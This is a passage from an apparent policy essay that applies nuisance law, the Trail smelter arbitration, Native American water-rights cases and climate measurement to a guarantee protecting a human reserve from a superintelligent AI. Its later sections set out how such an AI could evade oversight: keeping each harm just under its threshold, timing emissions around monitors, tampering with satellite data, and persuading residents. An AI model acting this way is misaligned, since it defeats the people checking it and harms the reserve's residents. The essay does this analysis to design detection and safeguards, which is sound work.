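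An AI's sunshade fits this pattern closely. Under the Florida rule, people would have no complaint unless the guarantee expressly mentioned sunlight.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin took a different view two decades later, in *Prah v. Maretti* (1982). Glenn Prah had built a house with solar collectors on the roof. Richard Maretti then bought the lot to the south and planned a house that would shade them, and the two could not agree on moving it a few metres. The court allowed Prah to sue for nuisance. The majority traced the old rule to three beliefs: that owners should build as they liked, that sunlight was valuable only for pleasure and illumination, and that a growing country needed rapid development. It found all three out of date, partly because sunlight had become a source of energy. But Prah won only the right to a trial, at which a judge would weigh his loss against Maretti's cost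 of avoiding it.

Justice William Callow dissented, arguing that an "invasion" of someone's enjoyment of land required something to enter it, so a house that merely blocked sunlight did not qualify. He also called solar heating an unusually sensitive use. Nuisance law counts only harm that would trouble a normal person in the community. Where machines own and use most property, an AI could argue that human breathing and growing wheat are unusually sensitive uses.

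Weighing one side's loss against the other's gain is also dangerous when one side is enormous, because the test protects people less as the AI's gain grows. If the AI's interests count at all, the benefit of a Dyson swarm that powers trillions of computers might outweigh one planet's loss of sunlight.

Wisconsin's legislature later passed a statute that needs no weighing. A structure is a private nuisance if it is built after a neighbour has installed a solar energy system and interferes with that system, so the installation date sets the baseline. The English doctrine of ancient lights also depended on time. An owner whose windows had received light for 20 years could usually keep it. Humanity has used the Sun for about 300,000 years, so its claim under that doctrine would be strong. But in 1904 the House of Lords held that the owner could insist only on enough light for ordinary comfort,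 and a room can lose a good deal of light before it falls below that level. A guarantee of "enough" sunlight would permit the same loss, so a clause should measure sunlight against past levels.

### Nozick's difficulty with pollution

The philosopher Robert Nozick looked for a principle behind such rules in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictured a line around each person's rights and asked whether others may cross it without consent if they pay compensation afterwards.

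One of Nozick's reasons for prohibiting some harms, even when the victims would be compensated, was fear. If anyone could break a person's arm for a fair price, everybody would live in dread of it, and those who were never attacked would get no compensation for their fear. Another was that compensation only returns victims to where they were, while someone who needs their consent must offer them a share of the benefit. Both reasons apply to a reserve. Residents who knew that the AI could darken the sky for a fee would worry every day, and they could not refuse.

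Pollution was hard to fit into this account, because every chimney and car sends something across someone's boundary. Nozick accepted that no society could forbid all pollution. He proposed allowing polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, and testing this by whether the people who benefit could afford to compensate everyone harmed. Air travellers, for example, would have to cover the cost of noise to people who live near airports. He had similar trouble with risk. Killing someone violates their rights, but a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them hardly seems to, and he could find no principled threshold at which a risk begins to violate rights.

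The economist David Friedman illustrates the problem with light in *The Machinery of Freedom*. Firing a powerful laser at a neighbour's front door plainly violates the neighbour's property rights. A torch beam differs only in strength, so an owner with absolute rights could forbid both, and nobody could switch on a light without permission from everyone who could see it.

Nozick's ability-to-pay test would hardly restrain a superintelligent AI. Compensation deters human neighbours because they notice the expense. But suppose an AI's activities cost each of 10 million people in a reserve $10,000 a year, or $100 billion. An AI with an economy a hundred times the size of today's world economy could pay that with about 0.001% of its income. The residents would then have to use the money to buy goods from the AI to replace crops they used to grow themselves.

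### The smelter at Trail

States faced the same choice between forbidding all crossings and forbidding harm. A zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, stood in a river gorge about 11 km north of the United States border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the valley and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitration in 1935. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1941), in the United Nations' series of arbitral awards, contains the decisions of 1938 and 1941. Canada had agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the tribunal added $78,000 for the period up to October 1937.

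The arbitrators knew of no international ruling on air pollution, so they relied on disputes between American states. They concluded that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause injury by fumes in another state, "when the case is of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. They left open whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty and awarded nothing for it. They also refused to compensate businesses whose customers had become poorer, because they considered that damage too remote.

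Their rules for running the smelter are a more useful model than this general principle. Two technical consultants first directed a study of the valley's air for about two and a half years, using balloons, aircraft and automatic gas recorders. The final decision then limited hourly sulphur emissions according to wind and turbulence. If a recorder between the smelter and the border showed too much gas while the wind was unfavourable, the operators had to cut emissions or shut down. Investigators from either country could inspect the plant. Canada would owe compensation for any damage that still occurred, even if the smelter had obeyed every limit, but only once the two governments had arranged how to settle claims.

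The United States had asked for fixed payments whenever the recorders measured gas above certain levels. The tribunal refused because such payments would unduly hamper the smelter. A reserve that cannot make an AI negotiate would do better with the American proposal, because penalties set in advance leave less to negotiate after a breach.

The Trail decision also contained a drafting mistake. Seven weeks after it came out, the consultants pointed out that a strict reading would often close the whole smelter, because the limits seemed to cover every trace of sulphur. They had meant only the untreated gas from the roasting plants. The tribunal sent both governments a letter confirming the narrower meaning. An AI that followed only the literal wording of its promise could exploit a mistake that favoured it, so the parties would need an agreed way to correct mistakes.

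### Significant harm and due diligence

The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, later wrote general articles on preventing harm across borders. The articles require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm in other states, or at least to minimise the risk (International Law Commission, 2001). Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real, objectively measurable effect on something like health, industry or farming. According to the commentary, deciding what is significant also involves a value judgement, which can change as people learn more or come to value a resource differently.

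States have to tolerate harm below the threshold. That is reasonable between human neighbours, whose economies grow slowly. But if an AI's industry doubled every year, the harm it caused could grow from a tenth of the threshold to above it in less than four years, so the reserve would need the right to object well before the harm reached the threshold.

The articles apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. The Commission left out harm from monetary and social policies to keep the subject manageable. The table shows roughly how each body of law would treat the five channels.

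| Channel | Trespass, as in Oregon | Nuisance, as in Wisconsin | The 2001 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sunlight | No, because nothing enters | Yes, if unreasonable | Yes, if significant |
| Waste heat | Possibly, as energy | Yes, if unreasonable | Yes, if significant |
| Polluted air | Yes, above a trifling amount | Yes, if unreasonable | Yes, if significant |
| Persuasion | No | No | No |
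| Buying up land | No | No | No |

None of these rules would help against persuasion or land purchases, and the 1982 resolution on satellite television was not binding.

The articles require due diligence from states. A state breaches this duty by failing to take proper care, and harm alone does not prove a breach. The standard is the care expected of a good government, and it increases with the danger. A state must assess hazardous projects and require authorisation before they start. It must also cooperate with the states at risk, but those states cannot veto a project.

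Strict liability is tougher because whoever causes the harm must pay even if they were careful. English judges applied it in the 1860s to a mill owner whose new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. Among states, the clearest example is the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, which makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

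Suppose an AI fits the best available filters to a factory, a freak storm destroys them, and the escaping dust ruins the reserve's harvest. Under a due diligence standard, the AI has done nothing wrong. Under strict liability, it owes compensation but may keep the factory running. If it guaranteed clean air in the reserve, it has broken that guarantee.

Due diligence is a poor standard for a superintelligent AI because the International Law Commission's test for risk depends on what a properly informed observer would have known, and no human observer would be as well informed as the AI. Due diligence also doesn't commit the AI to an outcome, which only a promise of results would do.

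States have a fair reason to prefer due diligence, since even a careful government can't prevent every accident. A promise of results would put the AI in breach through bad luck. Drafters can reduce this problem by setting the threshold above ordinary mishaps and by making repair, rather than the end of the agreement, the first consequence of a breach. Results clauses also don't cover danger that has not yet caused harm, whereas the Commission's articles cover even a small chance of disaster, such as an accident at a nuclear plant. A guarantee would therefore need a separate ban on named hazards, like breeding dangerous microbes beside the border, and inspections to enforce it.

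A promise to treat the reserve as well as the AI's own territory would not adequately protect it. In a dispute over British-built warships that served the Confederacy in the American Civil War, Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take "in their domestic concerns", but the arbitrators preferred a broader standard. A Swiss court, in a case that the Trail tribunal cited, required no more precautions at shooting ranges near a border between two cantons than at ranges in the interior. Equal treatment protects neighbours when a government has citizens of its own to look after. An AI with no citizens who breathe could keep its promise while letting the reserve's air become as polluted as the air in its factories.

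A reserve's own pollution could also weaken its complaints. In 1906 the United States Supreme Court refused to stop Chicago's sewage from flowing towards Missouri, partly because Missouri put sewage into the same river system. Humans will keep emitting carbon dioxide, so the guarantee should state that their emissions do not excuse the AI's.

### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, unanimously applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's summary, explains that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so a state can object to a breach even if it has suffered no special injury. The court's opinion does not bind states, as Freshfields notes in *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on states' legal obligations*, but a state that breaches the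 duty may have to end the harmful activity and pay compensation.

Climate change is hard to cover with any rule about harm because every state contributes to it and can blame the others. The court held that the number of contributors does not excuse any of them. It considered the wrongful act to be a state's failure to meet its obligations, not the emissions themselves. To receive compensation, a state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between that failure and its loss.

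Responsibility could be divided among several AIs in the same way. If ten AIs each had their own limit, the reserve could suffer ten times the harm permitted to each without any of them being in breach. A single limit on their combined harm would prevent this, provided that each AI is answerable when the total exceeds it. The guarantee could also let any human community enforce it, since outsiders might complain when the residents of a regional reserve had become too dependent on the AI to do so.

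### What a reservation needs to function

The landowners and states in these disputes were roughly equal in power. Native American reservations are a closer parallel to a reserve, because a much stronger government promised land to weaker peoples and largely wrote the terms.

In 1888 the tribes of the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana gave up most of their territory and kept a smaller, dry tract beside the Milk River. Their agreement with the government did not mention rights to the river's water. Settlers upstream then diverted so much of it that the tribes could not irrigate their fields. The settlers had not entered the reservation, but without water its land was almost useless. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the agreement implied a right to the water. The tribes had accepted a smaller territory in order to live by farming, and the court did not believe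 they had also given up the water they needed to farm. Where the text was unclear, the court read it as the tribes would have understood it.

Later courts had to say how much water this meant. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court measured five reservations' rights by the land they could practicably irrigate. It refused to use the expected number of residents, which it thought could only be guessed. In *Cappaert v. United States* (1976), it applied reserved water rights to Devils Hole, a desert pool on a federal reserve that is home to a rare fish. A ranch about 4 km away was pumping groundwater and lowering the pool. The courts limited the pumping to keep the water no more than about a metre below a copper washer fixed to the rock. The washer was the baseline and the permitted drop was the threshold, so anyone could check compliance by measuring the water level.

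The right can extend beyond water. In treaties of the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington state gave up large areas but kept the right to fish at their accustomed places. The state later built roads over streams and ran the water through culverts, many of which blocked salmon. Twenty-one tribes and the federal government sued in 2001. A federal appeals court held that a right to fish would be worthless without fish, so the state could not build and maintain culverts that kept salmon from their spawning grounds. The state had to replace hundreds of them, at a cost of billions of dollars. The Supreme Court divided four to four in 2018, which left the ruling in place without making it a precedent for the whole country.

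*Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023) marks the limit of these implied rights. Many homes on the Navajo reservation have no running water, and the tribe asked the courts to order the federal government to assess its water needs and plan how to meet them. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. It accepted that the treaty of 1868 had reserved water for the tribe, but found nothing in the text that required the government to take active steps to secure that water, whereas the treaty expressly promised schools, seeds and farm tools. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that the Navajo only wanted the government to identify the water rights it already held in trust for the tribe.

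A guarantee that only reserved land for humans could leave them like the Fort Belknap tribes before 1908, with land but no settled right to the water they needed. By the reasoning in *Winters*, a promise of a home for humans would include the sunlight and rain that make it habitable, even if the text mentioned neither. The Navajo ruling suggests that the AI would still have no duty to restore rain reduced by a volcano or human emissions unless the guarantee stated that duty.

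### What an AI would not inherit

The tribes won in *Winters* because the settlers had to obey a federal court. The tribes had no such protection against Congress, as the 1903 ruling on tribal land had confirmed, so their water was safe from the federal government only while it chose to respect its own law. A superintelligent AI would be in the same position as Congress, because no court could make it obey.

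The Trail settlement rested partly on reciprocity. The arbitrators observed that an American company might one day harm Canadian interests, so each country had reason to want fair rules. People in a reserve are unlikely to damage an AI's factories with their smoke. The AI also does not need their goodwill over fisheries, trade and defence, the way Canada and the United States needed each other's.

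Human judges also rely on experts whom other experts can contradict. At Trail, each government named a scientist, and the two ran the study together. A tribunal that heard a superintelligent AI's evidence would have nobody equally able to challenge it. That rules out any standard that depends on argument, such as whether a use of land is reasonable or whether harm was foreseeable. An implied right has the same problem, because somebody has to infer it, and the AI could always produce a better argument that the inference was wrong.

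The parts that survive can be applied without a judge, because a written threshold and baseline require no finding about reasonableness or care. The rule from *Winters* about unclear wording could survive in a modest form if the parties agreed in advance on examples of what would and would not breach each clause. Residents could then compare an event with the examples instead of debating the AI about what the words mean.

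The guarantee also needs to list what the territory must have to function. For a regional reserve, that would include direct sunlight and dark nights, temperature, air, ozone, rain, the flow of rivers and groundwater, and the fish that move in and out of its waters. The International Law Commission decided against listing hazardous activities because technology would soon make the list out of date. A superintelligent AI would invent new activities constantly, but the conditions that people and their crops need change very little over centuries, and botanists, doctors and farmers can write most of them down now.

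## Detecting a breach and tracing its cause

A written threshold protects people only if they can tell when the AI has crossed it. They need measurements that don't depend on the AI's own reports, and a way to separate the AI's effect from other causes of change in sunlight, heat and air. They also need to know that nobody has altered the readings. People already have much of this for sunlight, less for heat and air, and almost nothing for information and trade.

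### What people can measure

The best instruments for measuring sunlight compare its power with electrical power. Light enters a black cone through an opening of known size and warms it. A heater keeps the cone at a constant temperature while a shutter in front of it opens and closes. The heater needs less power when the shutter is open, and the difference is the power of the sunlight. *Solar irradiance measurements* (Kopp, 2025) puts the error of the best current measurements at about 0.016% and their drift at 0.0012% a year.

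The Sun's own output varies by more than that, rising and falling by 0.06% to 0.1% over a cycle of about 11 years. Sunspots crossing its face can dim it for several days, and in October 2003 they caused the largest short dip on record, 0.34%. Models suggest slower changes of 0.05% to 0.1% over a century, but nobody has observed one because continuous measurements from space began only in 1978.

Planets passing in front of the Sun show how small a shade the instruments can detect. *Greg Kopp's TSI Page* reports that Venus blocked about 0.1% of the Sun's light in 2004 and 2012, and that a satellite clearly recorded both dips. Mercury blocks only 0.003% to 0.005%, too little to distinguish from the Sun's normal variation in brightness.

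The table compares sunlight with the main measurements for heat and air. The figures other than those for sunlight are approximate.

| Quantity | Main instruments | Error | Natural variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | Satellites | 0.016% | 0.1% over the solar cycle, up to 0.34% for a few days |
| Heat building up in the Earth | Satellites and ocean floats | 0.27 W/m² for the 2006–2018 average | A few tenths of a W/m² from year to year |
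| Surface temperature | Weather stations, ships and buoys | 0.05 °C for a yearly global average | 0.1–0.2 °C from year to year |
| Carbon dioxide | Air samples | 0.1–0.2 ppm | About 6 ppm between seasons in Hawaii |
| Ozone | Ground instruments and satellites | 1% | 1% a year globally, tens of percent in a week locally |

Heat is the hardest of these to police. CERES, a set of instruments on several satellites, tracks changes in the light and infrared leaving the planet, but scientists have to set the absolute level using Argo, a fleet of thousands of drifting floats that measure ocean temperature. The two sources often disagree over short periods. *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* (2026) reports a significant drop in ocean heat uptake in 2015–16 that the satellites did not show, and finds that the difference begins to shrink when averaged over 36 months. Better statistical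 methods help where floats are few. *Improved Global Ocean Heat Content Estimation by Modeling Vertical Spatio-Temporal Dependence* (2026) reduces the uncertainty most for 2004 to 2008, when the fleet was still growing.

Even a 13-year average has an error of 0.27 W/m², nearly three times the 0.1 W/m² cap proposed earlier for the AI's waste heat. People therefore cannot enforce that cap with thermometers. They would have to count the AI's power plants and measure the heat each one gives off.

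### Satellites and funding lost in 2025 and 2026

Several of these instruments are near the end of their lives. NASA's Terra satellite, which carries two CERES sensors, was due to stop collecting science data on 1 December 2026 after 27 years, according to NASA's *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026*. Oxford (2026), in *Under CERES watch Earth radiation budget record reaches 25 years*, counted six working CERES sensors in January, so four remain without Terra's two. Considine (2026), in a set of NASA slides titled *Headquarters News And Perspective*, expects Aqua, which carries two of those four, to last until September 2027 at the latest, and Aura, which measures ozone, until August 2028 at the latest.

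Libera, the only planned successor to CERES, should launch in autumn 2027. TSIS-1, the most accurate instrument for measuring sunlight, began operating on the International Space Station in 2018 and was planned to last five years. Its successor, TSIS-2, has been delayed from 2025 to 2027. In *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades*, Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues expect Libera to be the only such instrument in space within a decade. Mauritsen says in Stockholm University's 2025 piece of the same title that "we are basically running our climate blindfolded" if Libera fails.

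Funding is also short. Considine's slides give NASA's Earth science budget as $2.15 billion for 2026 and the White House's request for 2027 as $1.02 billion. NASA has also replaced the science teams attached to individual missions with fewer teams. GeoXO, the next generation of American weather satellites, will have four satellites instead of six and two types of instrument instead of five. *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) cites a CNN report that one motive for these cuts was to limit the satellites' use for climate research. In 2025 the White House also proposed ending funding for the laboratory that measures carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where the record goes back to 1958.

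Later instruments cannot fully repair the damage from a gap in a record, and an AI accused of dimming the Sun could exploit such a gap. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed the launch of an instrument for measuring sunlight, which left a three-year gap in its series of measurements. Two other satellites covered the gap, but their measurements disagreed. Scientists who relied on one of them found that sunlight had risen by 0.005% a year between 1986 and 1996, while others found no rise. Other scientists soon discredited a claim, based on the supposed rise, that the Sun had caused up to 69% of the past century's warming.

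### A sunlight clause with numbers

A workable clause on total sunlight might read:

> The yearly average of sunlight reaching the Earth, adjusted to the Earth's average distance from the Sun and corrected for solar activity by the formula in the annex, will stay within 0.1% of 1,361 W/m². The uncorrected value will not fall more than 0.5% below that figure on any day. Dimming by the Moon or the planets does not count.

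The baseline is a fixed number because scientists keep correcting the historical record. In 2003 a new instrument measured solar irradiance 0.35% lower than all the others in orbit. Most specialists suspected an error in the new instrument, but years of laboratory tests showed that stray light had inflated the older readings. If the parties had signed a clause in 2000 using the old value as the baseline, the AI would have appeared to breach it three years later without doing anything. Chatzistergos (2026), in *Secular Trends in Solar Irradiance*, notes that different ways of joining the satellite records still imply conflicting long-term trends. The parties should also keep a reference instrument on the ground, so that they can tell a new calibration from a real change.

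The correction for solar activity uses sunspots, which dim the Sun, and faculae, the bright patches around them. Together they explain more than 90% of the variation in the Sun's brightness that the best instruments have recorded. People can observe both with telescopes on the ground, so the AI does not need to supply the data. The parties would have to agree on the formula before signing, because otherwise the AI could later propose a better one that also cleared it of a breach.

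If the AI starts to dim the Sun by 0.05% a year, the loss after t years is 0.05t percent. The average over the latest year is 0.05(t − 0.5) percent, which reaches the 0.1% threshold after two and a half years. The other rows of the table use the same threshold with different averaging. The eventual cooling is calculated from the earlier range of 1 to 1.8 °C for each percent of sunlight lost.

| Method | Years until breach | Sunlight lost by then | Eventual cooling |
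|---|---|---|---|
| One-year average, corrected for solar activity | 2.5 | 0.13% | 0.1–0.2 °C |
| One-year average, uncorrected | 1.5–3.5, depending on the solar cycle | 0.08–0.18% | 0.1–0.3 °C |
| Eleven-year average, uncorrected | 6.6 | 0.33% | 0.3–0.6 °C |

People would notice the dimming well before the breach. If the correction removes about 90% of the variation, it leaves an error of very roughly 0.01% in a yearly average. The AI's dimming would lower the first year's average by 0.025% and the second year's by 0.075%, so it would be clear by the second year. The dimming at that point would eventually cause no more than 0.2 °C of cooling, and the ocean would have delayed nearly all of it.

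An eleven-year average smooths out the solar cycle without any formula, but it reacts slowly. If the dimming doubled every year, the average would show a 0.1% loss only when the actual loss was 0.76%. Three years later the loss would reach 6%, enough to freeze the whole planet in some models. A one-year average would give more than five years of warning before that point. *Methodology to create a new Total Solar Irradiance record* (2017) also finds that errors in the sunlight record behave like flicker noise, which drifts slowly, so longer averaging reduces them less than it would reduce independent errors.

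A daily limit is needed as well as the yearly average because a loss of 0.1% over a year could mean slightly weaker sunlight every day or nearly nine straight hours of total darkness. The daily limit of 0.5% is a little above the deepest recorded dip in sunlight caused by sunspots.

Very slow dimming would escape this clause for a long time. Dimming of 0.001% a year would take a century to reach the threshold, and an instrument that drifts by 0.0012% a year could not detect it. Two accurate measurements made decades apart can do better than one continuous record. Kopp calculates that such dimming would total 0.04% after 40 years, which instruments accurate to 0.01% could detect. It would still be hard to rule out the Sun as the cause, since its own century-scale changes may be at least as large.

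The clause also needs limits for separate bands of the spectrum. Instruments that split sunlight by wavelength have errors of at least 0.24% and drift by more than 0.01% a year, so those limits would have to be looser, perhaps 1% for each band.

### Staying below every threshold at once

An AI that knows the thresholds can plan its activity to stay just below them. Suppose a guarantee sets five limits, mostly taken from figures discussed earlier, and the AI reaches 90% of each.

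| Channel | Limit on the AI's effect | Actual effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.1% less | 0.09% less | Cooling of about 0.22 W/m² |
| Waste heat | 0.1 W/m² | 0.09 W/m² | Warming |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.1 W/m² | 0.09 W/m² | Warming |
| Ozone | 1% less | 0.9% less | About 27,000 extra skin cancers a year worldwide |
| Fine dust | 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 4.5 micrograms | About 2,900 extra deaths a year in a reserve of 10 million |

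The first three nearly cancel out, so global temperature hardly changes. The last two do serious harm without any breach. The estimate for dust assumes 80,000 deaths a year in the reserve and the 8% rise in the death rate for every 10 micrograms. If the AI used separate limits for carbon dioxide, methane, fluorinated gases, waste heat and infrared from space, all five would push the temperature in the same direction and, at 0.09 W/m² each, eventually warm the Earth by about 0.3 °C.

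Workplace safety rules for mixtures of chemicals offer a remedy. An inspector divides the amount of each chemical by its limit and adds up the fractions, and the total may not exceed one. The fractions in the table add up to 4.5. Under this rule the AI could use all of one limit or a fifth of each of five. The rule requires a complete list of channels, and it crudely counts dust at its limit as equal to waste heat at its limit. But people can apply it with simple arithmetic, and the AI would no longer gain by spreading harm thinly across channels.

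The AI could also time its emissions to avoid detection. Satellites pass over a given place at predictable times, and a factory could release dust on days when the wind would carry it between monitoring stations. Inspectors can counter this by using portable instruments on dates they choose by rolling dice. If the AI exceeded a limit on 5% of days, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

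### Separating the AI's effect from other causes

Sunlight is again the easiest case, because a fainter Sun and a shaded Sun look different. Ultraviolet light with wavelengths below 300 nanometres carries about 1% of the Sun's energy but accounts for roughly 30% of the change in its total output over a solar cycle. If total output fell by 0.1% as part of that cycle, this band would fall by nearly 3%. A metal shade that caused the same total drop would cut every band by 0.1%.

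A second test compares sunlight readings from different places. The SOHO spacecraft, which began measuring sunlight near L1 in 1996, circles that point, staying more than 100,000 km from the line between the Earth and the Sun. By an original calculation, the shadow of the 1,430-km mirror described earlier would reach only about 5,500 km from that line at SOHO's distance. SOHO would therefore receive full sunlight while satellites near the Earth lost 1.7%. If the Sun itself had faded, all of them would record the loss.

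Changes in temperature have many possible causes, and climate scientists separate them with a method called fingerprinting. They run a climate model several times, each time with one cause, such as greenhouse gases or volcanoes, and record the pattern of warming and cooling it produces. They then look for the combination of patterns that best matches the observations:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here y is the observed change, each x is the pattern the model predicts for one cause, each β measures how strongly that pattern appears in the observations, and ε is the climate's natural variability. Scientists detect a cause if its β is clearly above zero. They attribute the change to it if β is also close to one, meaning the effect has the size the model predicts, and the other causes can't explain the change.

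| Cause | Near the ground | Stratosphere | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainter Sun | Cooler | Cooler | Ultraviolet falls most |
| Sunshade | Cooler | Cooler | All wavelengths fall equally |
| Volcano | Cooler | Warmer | Follows an eruption and fades within a few years |
| Sulphur released by the AI | Cooler | Warmer | No eruption |
| Greenhouse gases | Warmer | Cooler | The gases are measurable in air samples |
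| Waste heat | Warmer | Little change | Strongest near the machines |

For a single event, such as a heatwave, scientists compare the real world with a counterfactual one in which the suspected cause is absent. If the heatwave has a 1 in 50 chance each year in the real world and a 1 in 200 chance in the counterfactual, the cause has made it four times as likely. If that cause is the AI's activity, it is fair to say that the AI caused three quarters of the risk, though it would be misleading to say that it caused the heatwave itself.

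A chemical fingerprint cannot show whether the AI or humans released a gas if both produce it in the same way. Carbon dioxide from the AI's coal plants, for example, is identical to carbon dioxide from human ones. Measuring carbon-14 can show that the gas came from fossil fuel, but not who burned it. To find the AI's share, people would have to add up human emissions and subtract them from the total. Estimates of human fossil fuel emissions are uncertain by about 5%, or roughly 2 billion tonnes a year. If the AI hid its emissions inside that margin, it could add about 0.1 ppm a year to the atmosphere and would take some 60 years to use up the 7.5 ppm that the suggested cap allows.

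Gases that few factories make are much easier to trace. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, was falling more slowly than it should, apparently because somebody had begun to release about 13,000 tonnes a year. Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes when the wind blew from eastern China, and scientists used wind records to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to that region. The emissions then fell. This is encouraging for people who could not place instruments beside an AI's factories, because neither station was in China. But nobody could locate the rest, because too few stations stood downwind of other possible sources.

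The Earth's energy budget is a less encouraging example. Mauritsen and colleagues report that the planet's energy surplus reached 1.8 W/m² in 2023, twice what climate models predicted. The cause is "not well known". Much of the change seems to come from the Earth reflecting less sunlight, perhaps because of cleaner air, badly modelled sea temperatures or something else. The unexplained part, about 0.9 W/m², is nine times the suggested cap on the AI's waste heat. If an AI had been adding 0.1 W/m², the measurements would not have revealed it.

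### An opponent who knows the climate better

Climate scientists have never had to work against an opponent trying to defeat their methods. A superintelligent AI could release sulphur just after a volcanic eruption, when people would attribute the haze to the volcano. It could work out which activities would together produce a pattern like El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that returns every few years. It could also supply its own climate model, which might be more accurate than any human one and still be wrong about the AI's share of the change. If that model attributed less of the change to the AI than human models did, people would have no good way to tell whether the AI was correcting their error or protecting itself.

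Experiments would help more than arguments. People could pick a day at random, ask the AI to stop a suspected activity for that day, and see whether the measurements change. This works well for sunlight, which responds at once. Turning aside a shade that blocked 0.05% of the light would change the readings by five times the Sun's minute-to-minute flicker. For dust near the ground, a pause of a few weeks would be enough. The method fails for carbon dioxide and warming, which respond over decades. Even for sunlight, the AI could deny that it had a shade to turn aside.

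The parties could also settle the burden of proof in advance. One rule would hold the AI responsible for any change beyond the threshold unless people could confirm another cause for themselves, such as an eruption they saw or emissions they counted. The AI would sometimes have to repair natural damage, but it would probably have the resources to do so. The larger danger is that the rule would permit the AI to alter the climate whenever something went wrong, so it should let people choose between repair and leaving nature alone.

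### Tampering and what ground instruments can show

Satellites orbit outside most reserves. Even if a planetary reserve extends to an altitude of 100 km, every satellite is in space that the AI controls. The AI could jam satellites, dazzle their sensors or add a small drift to their data. The guarantee could explicitly protect human satellites, but people would still need a way to notice interference.

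Extra instruments help only if they are independent. The instruments that disagreed with the new one in 2003 came from several teams, but nearly all had the same flaw, a wide front opening that let in stray light. Two instruments are also too few, because if they disagree, people can't tell which is wrong. The readings from the pair on China's FY-3E satellite, for example, differ by more than their combined margins of error. People would need at least three designs, preferably from countries that do not trust one another, and the AI should not have made any of their chips.

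Ground instruments are safer from interference but much less accurate, because the air varies far more than the Sun. The Smithsonian Institution measured sunlight from mountains and deserts between 1902 and 1962, and its best value, 1,357 W/m², was within 0.3% of today's. Its record of changes was far less certain, and later scientists disagreed about whether it shows any effect of solar activity, a question related to the one *On the Relation between Solar Activity and Clear-Sky Terrestrial Irradiance* (2012) examines. In the 1830s the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured sunlight with a blackened container of water and a thermometer, and his estimate was about 10% too low. Anyone in a reserve could build his device and understand every part, but the Earth could freeze before the device showed a reliable change. With good modern instruments on the ground, people could probably detect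 a lasting loss of about 1%, ten times the threshold in the clause.

A telescope can detect a smaller solid shade than measurements of total sunlight can. A disc at L1 that blocked 0.1% of the light would look about as wide as Venus did when it crossed the Sun in 2012, which people could see through eclipse glasses. One that blocked only 0.001% would look a little over half as wide as Mercury does when it crosses the Sun. That is too small for the best sunlight instruments to detect, but it would be visible through a small telescope with a solar filter. To hide the disc, the AI would have to intercept the light reaching every such telescope. People could also compare daylight with moonlight, because the disc's shadow would miss the Moon for most of each month, so days would grow dimmer and moonlit nights would not. Dust and swarms of small collectors near the Sun would leave no visible spot,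 so people would still have to measure total sunlight to detect them.

Old samples and records can provide a baseline from before anyone had a reason to falsify it. Scientists have stored tanks of clean air from Cape Grim in Tasmania since 1978, and polar ice holds air bubbles that are hundreds of thousands of years old. A laboratory inside the reserve could compare these with today's air. Digital archives are easier to alter without trace, so people should print the key figures and keep copies in many places inside the reserve. To change the baseline, an AI would then have to enter the reserve and replace the paper copies, a breach that guards can look for.

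### Indicators for information and trade

Sunlight can be measured in standard units, so two instruments measuring the same sunlight should agree, whatever their owners want to find. There is no comparable unit for independent judgement or for control of an economy. Governments and researchers use substitute measures, and an AI could make each of these look good while the judgement or control it is meant to track got worse.

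The simplest indicator is the share of land that outsiders own, since clerks can read it from a register. But the register could show 100% local ownership even if residents had leased every field to the AI for 99 years, mortgaged it to the AI's bank, or promised their whole harvest or power output in advance. A land indicator would have to count leases, debts and long contracts as well as titles, and give more weight to water and good soil than to desert.

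Dependence on imports is harder to measure because spending on an import doesn't show how much a reserve needs it. A reserve might spend 1% of its income on fertiliser and lose half its food without it. A more useful measure is the time that stocks would last divided by the time that local producers would need to replace the imports. If a reserve has one year of fertiliser in store and needs three years to build a plant, the ratio is one third. Any ratio below one means there would be a shortage if imports stopped. This measure can also mislead, because a reserve may buy its fertiliser from a human neighbour whose factory runs on the AI's power. Inspectors would therefore have to trace each supply chain back to its source.

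Diversity of opinion is a poor measure of independent thought. If the AI moved everyone 8 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, the spread of opinion would not change. In the parliament described earlier, where 45 of 100 members wanted a higher heat cap, six more votes would reverse the decision and leave the chamber more evenly divided. An AI could even increase the diversity of opinion by encouraging quarrels about everything except its own interests. Agreement doesn't prove manipulation either, since most people in a well-informed society agree that smoking causes cancer.

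A better test would apply the counterfactual method by choosing some towns at random, keeping them out of contact with the AI for a year, and comparing their opinions with those of the other towns. With 1,000 people in each group and opinions that typically vary by 30 points from person to person, a survey could detect a gap of about 3 points, far less than the 13-point effect of a single conversation with today's AI. If people within a town tend to think alike, the survey would need more towns. But the isolated towns would still hear the AI's arguments from friends elsewhere, and a year without contact would not undo the effects of decades of advice. The AI would also know about the experiment and could wait until it ended to influence people. Even a clear gap would show only that the AI had influenced people, which it could have done by teaching them something true.

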